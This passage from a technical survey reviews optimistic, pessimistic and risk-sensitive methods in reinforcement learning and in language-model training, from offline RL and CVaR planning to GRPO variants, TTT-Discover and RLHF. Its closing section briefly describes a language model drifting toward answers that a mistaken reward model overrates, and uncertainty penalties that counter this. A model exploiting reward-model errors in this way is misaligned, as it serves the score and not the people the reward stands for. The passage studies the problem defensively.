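shortfall ≤ −(sum of ι along the agent's own path) + (sum of ι along the best policy's path),

with both sums averaged over possible paths. Pessimism makes ι positive everywhere, so the first term can only help, and the remaining error depends on data about the best policy. Optimism makes ι negative and leaves the error along the agent's own path, where an online agent collects its data.

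The remaining offline error is unavoidable because no algorithm can reliably find the best policy if the data barely cover it. For MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that their method matches the lower bound up to factors of the dimension and the horizon. They don't assume that the data cover every state and action, which was a usual assumption in earlier theory. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the same kind of penalty with a term, gradually reduced during training, that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

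These guarantees hold for each problem separately, and a Bayesian agent that trusts its prior doesn't need them. With a uniform prior, the arm with two successes in two trials has a posterior mean of 0.75, above the 0.70 of the well-known arm. If success rates are in fact uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the new arm is better on average, and the pessimist loses an average of 0.05 per round by avoiding it. An agent that can't learn anything more has no reason to explore, but it also has no reason to be pessimistic if it is risk-neutral and its prior is correct. Pessimism protects it when the prior is wrong, as in the example, where all ten arms have the same mediocre success rate.

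### Aversion to both kinds of uncertainty

A robust agent averages over the noise within each model and is cautious only about which model is true. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in many applications the agent should be averse to both the noise and the uncertainty about the model. In their example, an automated taxi starts the day without knowing which roads are busy, which is epistemic uncertainty. The traffic lights are random however well it knows the city. The taxi usually arrives very late only when it is unlucky with both the roads and the lights.

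Rigter and colleagues' agent plans in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where its belief is part of the state. It maximises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of its total return, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. They prove that this equals the expected return against an adversary that can raise the probability of any complete history by a factor of at most 1/α. The adversary can use this factor to make bad models more probable, to make bad luck within a model more probable, or to do some of both.

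Suppose the direct route takes 40 minutes if the roads are busy (probability 0.2) and the lights are also against the taxi (probability 0.5), and 10 minutes otherwise. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 10. This is enough to make both busy roads (a factor of 5) and bad lights (a factor of 2) certain. The taxi therefore plans for 40 minutes and chooses a detour that always takes 15, even though the direct route averages 13.

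Such an agent will still explore if exploring is safe. Suppose it can spend one minute finding out whether the roads are busy, then take the direct route if they are clear and the detour if they aren't. The journey takes 11 or 16 minutes, and for any α above 0.25 this plan has a better CVaR than either route on its own.

Solving the game exactly is infeasible because the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially and the adversary has a continuous range of moves. Rigter and colleagues search a tree of possible futures and use Bayesian optimisation to pick promising moves for the adversary. Their method significantly outperformed the baselines on two test problems.

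In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) replace the posterior with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that fit the data well enough. They test this on a driving task in a small grid. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The reward is −1 for each step, −8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and 40 for reaching the goal. The average return is 20.4 for the direct route and 14 for the detour.

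The agents plan from a fixed dataset with between 1 and 50 observations of each hazard cell. For each cell, the credal set contains every crash probability under which the data are at least 15% as likely as under the best estimate. If no crashes were observed, the highest probability in the set is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

| Agent | Hazard rarely observed | Hazard well observed |
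|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected return under the best estimate | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Maximises CVaR under the best estimate | Shortcut, if the data contain no crash | Detour |
| Maximises CVaR under the worst case in the credal set | Detour | Detour |

The second agent is averse to rare disasters but estimates their probability at zero until one appears in the data. On a larger map, where each hazard cell has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash, this agent still crossed the hazard in 73% of runs with 90 observations per cell and was safe only with at least 167. The credal agent never crashed on either map.

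However, the credal agent's results don't show that epistemic caution raises the average return. The agent gives up 6.4 per drive on average by avoiding the shortcut. More data wouldn't change its choice, because at α = 0.1 the worst tenth of drives on the shortcut all end in a crash, even when the agent knows the exact probabilities. An agent that was cautious only about the unknown, maximising its worst-case expected return, would eventually take the shortcut. By the paper's numbers, it would need roughly 70 observations of each hazard cell, but the experiment stopped at 50.

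The example also shows how worst cases add up. The detour's ordinary cells have 1,000 safe observations each, but their combined worst-case crash probability is still 4.6%. With 100 observations each, it would be 38%, and the agent would have little reason to consider the detour safe.

### Starting cautious and ending exploratory

Both offline learning and the driving task separate collecting data from acting on it. An online agent has to do both at once, and permanent caution can keep it from collecting the data it needs. Some online methods for robust MDPs therefore add a bonus for rarely tried actions. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, add such a bonus to an agent that applies CVaR to the posterior. Song and colleagues point out that the bonus is largest early on, so it can outweigh the caution when the agent's estimates are least reliable.

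The quantile method of Song and colleagues instead uses one mechanism for both attitudes. For known rewards and a discount factor γ, its Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ × the α-quantile of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the quantile is over the posterior for the transition probabilities P. This has the same form as the equation behind Bayes-UCBVI, which uses only high quantiles. After n tries of an action, the quantile differs from the true average by about

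z(α) × (standard deviation of V(s′)) / √n,

plus random error that averages to zero. Here z(α) is the α-quantile of a standard normal distribution, which is −1.28 at α = 0.1, zero at 0.5 and 1.28 at 0.9. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the penalty at α = 0.1 is 0.13 after 25 tries and 0.013 after 2,500. Song and colleagues prove that for any fixed α and any fixed policy that keeps visiting every state, the resulting shift in the policy's value fades like 1/√N in the total number of observations N.

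Using a low quantile in every state gives a weak guarantee about the whole policy. To be 90% sure that a policy's true value is at least the computed value in all 16 states of a small grid, the theorem requires α = 0.0066 at each step. Maximising the 10% quantile of a policy's overall value would be less conservative, but is NP-hard in general.

One of their examples shows how epistemic risk aversion can help. A risky action leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which. Planning with the posterior mean can favour the risky action despite a substantial probability of a large, permanent loss, whereas an agent that plans with a low quantile chooses the safe action.

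In the second example, the agent can first take a harmless step that reveals which of two models is true. An agent whose quantile stays low never takes this step, because it values the later gamble as a loss without accounting for what it will have learned by then. It learns nothing by staying put, so it makes the same choice forever. With γ = 0.9 and a safe reward of 0.5 per step, its regret grows by 3.1 at every step if the good model is true. The greedy agent gets stuck in camp in the same way, and caution makes this problem worse.

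Song and colleagues therefore change the quantile as the agent learns. At the kth update of the plan, the level for an action is

α = 1 − δ × (tries of this action / average tries per action) × log(2k)/√k,

or a fixed minimum if that is higher. The parameter δ sets how long the caution lasts. With the settings for their ten-state test (δ = 10 and a minimum of 0.2), an action the agent has never tried passes the median after about 30 updates, or 300 steps. An action with an average number of tries would take about 54,000 updates, far more than the experiment had. The agent thus becomes optimistic about neglected actions quite early and stays cautious about familiar ones, where the penalty is small anyway.

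For S states, A actions and T steps, their bound on Bayesian regret is of order

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)² + δSA√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the minimum level. The middle term is the price of early caution. It matches the first term if δ = 1/√(SA), but with δ = 10 and 20 state-action pairs it is about 45 times as large. A second bound, also of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)² for large T, compares the agent with the best cautious policy instead of the best policy in the true MDP.

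The proof relies on the agent's value estimate eventually being optimistic. The true average exceeds the α-quantile with probability 1 − α, and the sum of these probabilities over all actions is at most δSA log(2k)/√k. With the experimental settings, this bound falls below 1 only after about 12 million updates, so we can't use the theorem to draw conclusions about the experiments.

The first experiment uses RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward at the left end and a distant, much larger one at the right. With ten states, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew linearly. The agent with a changing quantile reached the right end and had lower regret than Thompson sampling.

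The second experiment uses a slippery grid with a shortcut that drops the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. All the quantile agents had lower regret than Thompson sampling, which sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed quantile levels, 0.3 generally did better than the less cautious 0.5, but the more cautious 0.1 could do worse than 0.3.

Neither experiment included an agent with an optimistic bonus, such as K-learning, so the results don't show that starting cautiously works better than starting optimistically. The holes are also fairly mild, because the agent has a 20% chance of climbing out at each step.

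### Letting results decide

An agent can also choose its attitude by trial and error. Deep actor-critic agents often correct for overestimated values by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a form of pessimism that can also discourage exploration. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a bandit algorithm choose before each episode. The agent learns from

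average of the critics + β × disagreement between the critics,

with β either 0 or −1, and the bandit favours whichever value was followed by an improvement in return. If the critics estimate 10 and 14, the agent uses 12 or 9.2, so the pessimistic setting is lower than both. Moskovitz and colleagues describe β = 0 as optimistic because the average is usually too high, but neither setting adds a bonus for uncertainty.

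Optimism did better on one simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, and pessimism did better on another, Hopper. The switching agent matched the better attitude on each. On a third robot, it grew more pessimistic for the first half of training and then more optimistic. Across ten seeds, it significantly outperformed the pessimistic agent it was built on in six of seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, it scored 13,144 and the pessimistic agent scored 9,566, but learning the whole distribution of returns raised the score to 11,170 even without switching.

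Pessimism here corrects a bias in the estimates and doesn't protect the robot from harm. The method must run whole episodes with each attitude to find out which works better, so it suits simulators, where a fall only ends the episode.

### Whether the agent can recover

K-learning follows the opposite schedule to Song and colleagues', with bonuses for uncertainty that are largest in the first episode, when the agent has tried nothing, and shrink afterward. These large early bonuses are compatible with its regret bound because every episode starts afresh. A mistake loses at most one episode's reward and provides data that make the same mistake less likely, so the agent can eventually stop making mistakes.

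The safe-or-unknown problem shows what happens without this assumption. The safe option gives 0.5 per round, and the unknown option gives 1 every round with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0 every round. Suppose discovering the bad case also damages the agent, which then earns nothing for d rounds. Trying the unknown option first now earns 0.7T − 0.3 − 0.3d on average over T rounds, compared with 0.5T for the safe option. With ten rounds, trying it is worthwhile if repairs take five rounds or fewer. If the damage is permanent, trying it earns only 0.4T on average, so the agent should always take the safe option. In all these cases, K-learning with each round treated as a new episode picks the unknown option in the first round with probability 74%, because it doesn't account for damage that carries over between rounds.

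A Bayes-optimal agent acts optimally in every case without any risk aversion, provided its model includes irreversible damage. Agents that can't plan as far ahead can use optimism as a substitute for calculating the value of information, and pessimism as a substitute for calculating the expected loss from such damage. Which is better depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes and has enough time left to use what it learns from them.

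A designer may not know which mistakes are permanent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that doesn't need a list of dangers. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models that together hold most of its posterior probability. For almost any event that has never happened, some model fits all the data so far and predicts disaster if the event happens. An agent pessimistic enough to keep such models in its set avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent causes no unprecedented event in a chosen complexity class. The result doesn't require a finite number of states.

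Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It learns from what the mentor does, defers less often over time, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an ideal because it is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

The same reasoning rules out unprecedented good events, because the agent can't tell them from bad ones in advance using its data. If the mentor has never left camp, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't leave either, and it loses 0.6 in every episode if the ridge is rich. An epistemic risk-seeker would go to the ridge early because nobody has been there.

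## Risk-seeking objectives in training language models

Developers now also use the exponential objective to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The question is the state and each full answer counts as one action, so an episode has only one step.

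Such training often makes a model's answers more alike. The model gets more questions right on the first try, but its chance of solving a hard question given many tries can stagnate or fall. Researchers measure this chance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, its pass@1 on that question is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%.

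### The exponential formula over a model's own answers

To keep the answers varied, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each question with

J = (1/β) log E exp(βr(y)),

where r(y) is the score of answer y and the expectation runs over the answers that the model itself writes.

This is the exponential certainty equivalent with β = 1/τ. As in ReMax, the spread comes from the model's own random sampling, so it isn't epistemic. It isn't environment noise either, because the checker always gives a given answer the same score.

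For a single question, the best behaviour is the same for every β. J can never exceed the highest possible score, and a model reaches that limit by always writing a top-scoring answer. But β affects the path that training takes and, because one network has to answer every question, how much each question counts.

Training gives each answer in a group the weight

A(y) = (1/β) [exp(βr(y)) / (average of exp(βr) over the group) − 1].

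Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight becomes the answer's score minus the group's average score. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, uses this difference, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the weights for a group of four answers.

| Score | Weight as β → 0 | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 8 |
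|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

At β = 2, the answer with a score of 0.6 gets a slightly negative weight even though it is better than average. At β = 8, training hardly distinguishes between the three lower answers. A very large β also slows learning, because no weight can exceed (N − 1)/β in a group of N answers.

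Ignoring merely decent answers can help a model that favors one of them learn to prefer a better one. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the model plays them 1%, 90% and 9% of the time. An ordinary gradient step makes the best arm less likely, because the second arm is also better than average and the model plays it far more often. With β = 4, the step makes the best arm more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always has this effect. In their test with 100 arms, the model started out concentrated on an arm with a reward of 0.6. It stayed there when trained with β below 4, but moved to the best arm, which had a reward of 1, when β was 4 or more.

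The proof uses the exact gradient, which includes every arm, even one the model plays once in a million tries, but a language model learns only from the answers it writes. If it solves a question once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. In a group without one, all the scores are 0, so all the weights are 0 for any β. The objective can therefore reinforce a rare correct answer only after the model has written it.

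### Risk-sensitive GRPO and pass@k training

If answers are simply right or wrong and the model solves a question with probability p, the objective for that question is

(1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)).

This is a concave function of p, so the same gain in p raises the objective more on hard questions than on easy ones. At β = 2, its slope falls from 3.2 at p = 0 to 0.43 at p = 1, whereas average reward has a slope of 1 throughout. An objective that is risk-seeking across the answers to one question is therefore risk-averse across questions, because it scores equal success rates higher than a mixture of high and low ones with the same average.

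Other researchers train on pass@k itself, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also concave. The table compares the weight of a correct answer under average reward, the exponential objective, and a pass@k method by Mahdavi and co-authors that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Objective | Model solves 10% | Model solves 50% | Model solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
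| Exponential, β = 2 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Pass@4 | 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

Pass@4 training gives almost no weight to a question once the model usually gets it right. In a version by Chen and co-authors, the weight drops to exactly zero. If 13 of 16 answers are correct, for example, any four include a correct one, so the estimated pass@4 is already 100%. The exponential objective keeps some weight on such questions, which should help pass@1.

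The results on six mathematics benchmarks fit this. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32 for three open models. Jiang and colleagues used β = 2 for their method, risk-sensitive GRPO.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
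| Qwen3-4B | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

On the 7B model, the exponential objective didn't find the most solutions. The methods of Mahdavi and Chen scored higher on pass@32, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but lower on pass@1, at 26.2% and 26.3%.

When given hundreds of tries per question, several models did worse after GRPO training than before it. Risk-sensitive GRPO avoided this decline in some models, but not in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that good answers were too far from what those two models initially wrote.

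Neither lowering β during training nor raising it for harder questions improved pass@1 over a constant β of 2. K-learning, by contrast, has to keep adjusting its risk parameter. The difference may be because the premium here disappears by itself when all the model's answers to a question are correct.

### TTT-Discover: training for a single record

Someone looking for a faster program or a better mathematical construction needs only one good solution, so the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single such problem and keep the best solution it writes. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

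They use the exponential objective but found no constant β that worked well. A large β made early training unstable, and a small one produced almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts. If q is the distribution that gives each attempt a share proportional to exp(βr), the method picks the β at which

KL(q ‖ uniform) = log 2.

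The shares are then as concentrated as if half the attempts split the total evenly and the other half got nothing. For the four scores in the earlier example, β is about 4.2 and the best attempt gets 78% of the total. If the scores were instead 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 1, the gaps would be a tenth as large, β would rise to 42, and the best attempt would still get 78%. With β fixed at 2, the same change in scores would cut the best attempt's share from 53% to 28%, close to the 25% of an even split.

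TTT-Discover set several records. It lowered the upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting a set of integers in two, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a matrix routine for graphics processors that ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It didn't beat the record on another math problem, an inequality, or in another chip competition. The best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model on the Erdős problem also beat the old record, with a bound of 0.380906.

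Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the matrix routine. In some versions, attempts could start from an earlier solution; in others, they all started from scratch. The table gives the fastest program's running time in microseconds.

| Training objective | Building on earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 1,484 | – |
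| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

The exponential objective made a large difference when attempts could build on earlier solutions, but almost none otherwise. Average-reward training helped little in either case. A constant β of 2 did fairly well, even though Jiang and colleagues had chosen that value for scores of 0 and 1 rather than inverse running times. Tuning it further might have narrowed the gap.

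The rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on is also the only part of TTT-Discover that responds to a lack of experience. It scores each solution by the best result obtained from it so far, plus a bonus proportional to

√(1 + T) / (1 + n),

where T is the number of choices made so far and n counts how often the method has built on this solution or its descendants. The bonus is larger for solutions that already score well. Its dependence on n and T is nearly the same as that of K-learning's scheduled bonus, √t/n. The exponential objective then learns from whatever the attempts produce.

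### RiskPO and the case for risk aversion

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) recommends a risk-averse objective instead for the same kind of training. The method groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. Training then puts extra weight on bundles in the lowest 20% of scores, ordinary weight on those in the middle, and none on the top 20%.

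Suppose the cut-offs are at scores of 2 and 4 and the lowest group counts double. Bundles with scores from 0 to 5 then get weights of −6, −4, −2, −1, 0 and 0. An extra correct answer raises the weight by 2 if the bundle's score is below 2, by 1 if it is 2 or 3, and not at all if it is 4 or more.

Ren and colleagues argue that this keeps the model's answers varied. They show that a small training step changes the entropy of the answers by approximately minus the step size times the covariance between an answer's weight and its log-probability. Entropy therefore falls when training reinforces answers that are already likely. They prove that their weights have a lower covariance with log-probability than average-reward weights do if the model is most confident on the questions it answers best and worst. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model supported this assumption.

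RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for the best competing method and 40.4% for GRPO. About 60% of its lead over the best competitor comes from three more correct answers on two competitions with 30 questions each, so the lead is less solid than it looks. In another test, Ren and colleagues gave extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles instead. Entropy dropped sharply, and accuracy on easier problems stalled at 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version.

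This appears to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found the lowest entropy at β = 0 and higher entropy with risk-seeking, but the two groups apply their risk attitudes to different distributions. Jiang and colleagues seek risk across answers to one question, while Ren and colleagues avoid risk across bundles of questions. Both objectives favour questions the model usually fails, though neither group tested the other's. The risk-seeking version that did badly favoured bundles the model already handled well, so its failure is weak evidence about risk-sensitive GRPO.

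The methods do differ when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. Risk-sensitive GRPO gets no training signal from such a question. RiskPO still gives the answers nonzero weights, which Ren and colleagues count as an advantage. However, those weights differ only because of the other questions in each bundle, so they don't indicate which wrong answer came closest. And since RiskPO's weights are never positive, training lowers the probability of whatever the model wrote, which may account for some of the extra entropy. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues saw entropy collapse quickly under a pass@k method whose weights are never negative.

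### UG-TTT: adding a measure of ignorance

None of these objectives estimates what the model has yet to learn. UG-TTT, introduced in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026), adds such an estimate to TTT-Discover. It trains five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on top of the same frozen language model, and treats disagreement between the adapters as epistemic uncertainty.

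For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt, the disagreement is

H(average of the five predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy. This is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of adapter. If all five adapters consider two tokens equally likely, it is zero, because they agree that either will do. If three are certain of one token and two are certain of the other, it is 0.67. Most tokens in a program are brackets, keywords and other routine text, so Riaz and colleagues average only over the 7% of tokens with the most disagreement.

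UG-TTT then compares this average across the attempts in a group and adds a bonus to the weight of those with above-average disagreement. The bonus depends on β. At β = 4.2, an attempt one standard deviation above the group's average gains 21% of the typical size of a weight, and at β of 20 or more it gains 100%. Because β rises as the scores in a group become more similar, the bonus has more influence when the scores are less useful for telling which attempt is better.

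The adapters learn from the same attempts, so they soon become nearly identical unless something prevents it, as ensembles often do. To prevent this, Riaz and colleagues stack the matrices that determine which inputs each adapter responds to, and add a term that rewards a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. For two adapters with one row of length 1 each, the norm is 1.41 if the rows are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. On a problem of packing 26 circles into a square, removing this term cut the average disagreement between adapters from 0.022 to 0.0000066.

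The table gives the best reward on four problems after 384 attempts each. It also gives the entropy, in bits, of the types of solution the model was writing at the end.

| Problem | Best reward, baseline | Best reward, UG-TTT | Entropy, baseline | Entropy, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
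| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

UG-TTT produced more varied solutions on every problem and achieved a higher best reward on three of the four. Its circle packing matched the best result of TTT-Discover, which had a budget of 25,600 attempts. The other results were well short of the records. For example, the reward of 0.6406 corresponds to a bound of 1.561, while TTT-Discover reached 1.505 with the same base model.

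The evidence that UG-TTT achieves better rewards is weak. Riaz and colleagues ran each problem with a single random seed. They also used a feature that ends an attempt early when the adapters mostly agree, but turned it off for two problems after finding that it lowered the best reward on them. With the feature on, UG-TTT scored 0.8415 on the second inequality and 2.6150 on the Erdős problem, both below the baseline. If the feature had been on for every problem, UG-TTT would have beaten the baseline on two problems instead of three.

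It is also unclear whether the bonus helps. Riaz and colleagues removed the nuclear-norm term but never removed the bonus while keeping the adapters apart. Five different adapters might produce more varied programs even without the bonus.

The bonus formula divides the differences in disagreement by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce a bonus of the usual size unless they are exactly zero. This implies that the bonus doesn't vanish as the adapters become alike, contrary to the paper's claim. The differences that remain may be mostly numerical noise. Because of the same division, the bonus in the full method doesn't shrink as the adapters learn, whereas K-learning's does.

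Even a reliable measure of this disagreement would not be a posterior over rewards, because the adapters predict the next token rather than the finished program's score. They could agree on every token of a program whose score is uncertain, or disagree about two ways of writing the same program.

### CURIO: curiosity as an alternative

Prediction error can supply a bonus without an ensemble. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. Tokens that weren't the model's first choice get a bonus if the prediction error is larger than usual and a penalty if it is smaller. The weight on this signal falls during training, which otherwise follows TTT-Discover.

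With each of three model sizes, CURIO's average result over three runs was better than TTT-Discover's on five of six mathematical problems and equal on the sixth, circle packing. Most gains were small. The largest was on a problem about Hadamard matrices, where the largest model scored 0.928 with CURIO and 0.785 with TTT-Discover. The comparison somewhat favours CURIO, because Feng and colleagues chose the initial weight of the bonus separately for most tasks, after seeing which value worked best on each.

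Prediction error can be high for reasons other than inexperience. The small network takes only one internal state as input, while the language model also uses everything it wrote earlier, so some of the error may never go away. The error can also be misleadingly low, because the network learns how to encode the states and could make prediction trivial by encoding them all alike. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

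### Uncertainty in learning from human feedback

No program can check whether an answer is helpful or polite, so developers have people compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward model to their choices and train the language model to score well on it. The system has to learn this reward from limited data, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic in the original sense. Whether to seek or avoid that uncertainty depends on the stage of training.

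When choosing which comparisons to ask people for, the system should seek epistemic uncertainty, which can be measured by disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. Suppose the ensemble considers two possible comparisons. For the first, every model predicts that people will split evenly. For the second, half the models predict a 90% chance that people will prefer the left answer, and the other half predict a 90% chance that they will prefer the right one. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but only the second comparison helps to show which models are correct. The mutual information between people's preference and which model is correct is 0 for the first comparison and 0.37 nats for the second.

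In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and three co-authors chose which pairs of answers to compare using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty. Their best method, a form of Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions at random from the model's posterior distribution and selects the answer that each one rates highest. In experiments with simulated feedback, it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that ignored uncertainty. Choosing pairs only by how much the reward functions disagree about them is less efficient, because it can use comparisons to find out which of two bad answers is worse.

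A language model trained against a fixed reward model should avoid answers whose reward is uncertain. Suppose four reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and a strange answer scores of 6, 1, 3 and 0. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, so training on the average would favour it, even though the 6 may be one model's mistake. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average lowers the strange answer's score to 0.2 and the ordinary answer's only to 1.9.

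The exponential objective would make such mistakes more harmful. If the reward model's errors on one style of answer are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and it makes no errors on another style of equal quality, the objective at β = 2 scores the first style one point higher. TTT-Discover avoids this problem to the extent that its checkers measure what people want.

Zhai and co-authors proposed a penalty of this kind in a 2023 paper on uncertainty-penalized reinforcement learning from human feedback. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of adapters and used the nuclear norm to keep the adapters different, as Riaz and colleagues later did. But their adapters predict rewards, and they subtract the disagreement, whereas UG-TTT adds it. A system can combine the two approaches by sending answers with high disagreement to human raters and training the language model to avoid such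 answers until the raters have judged them.
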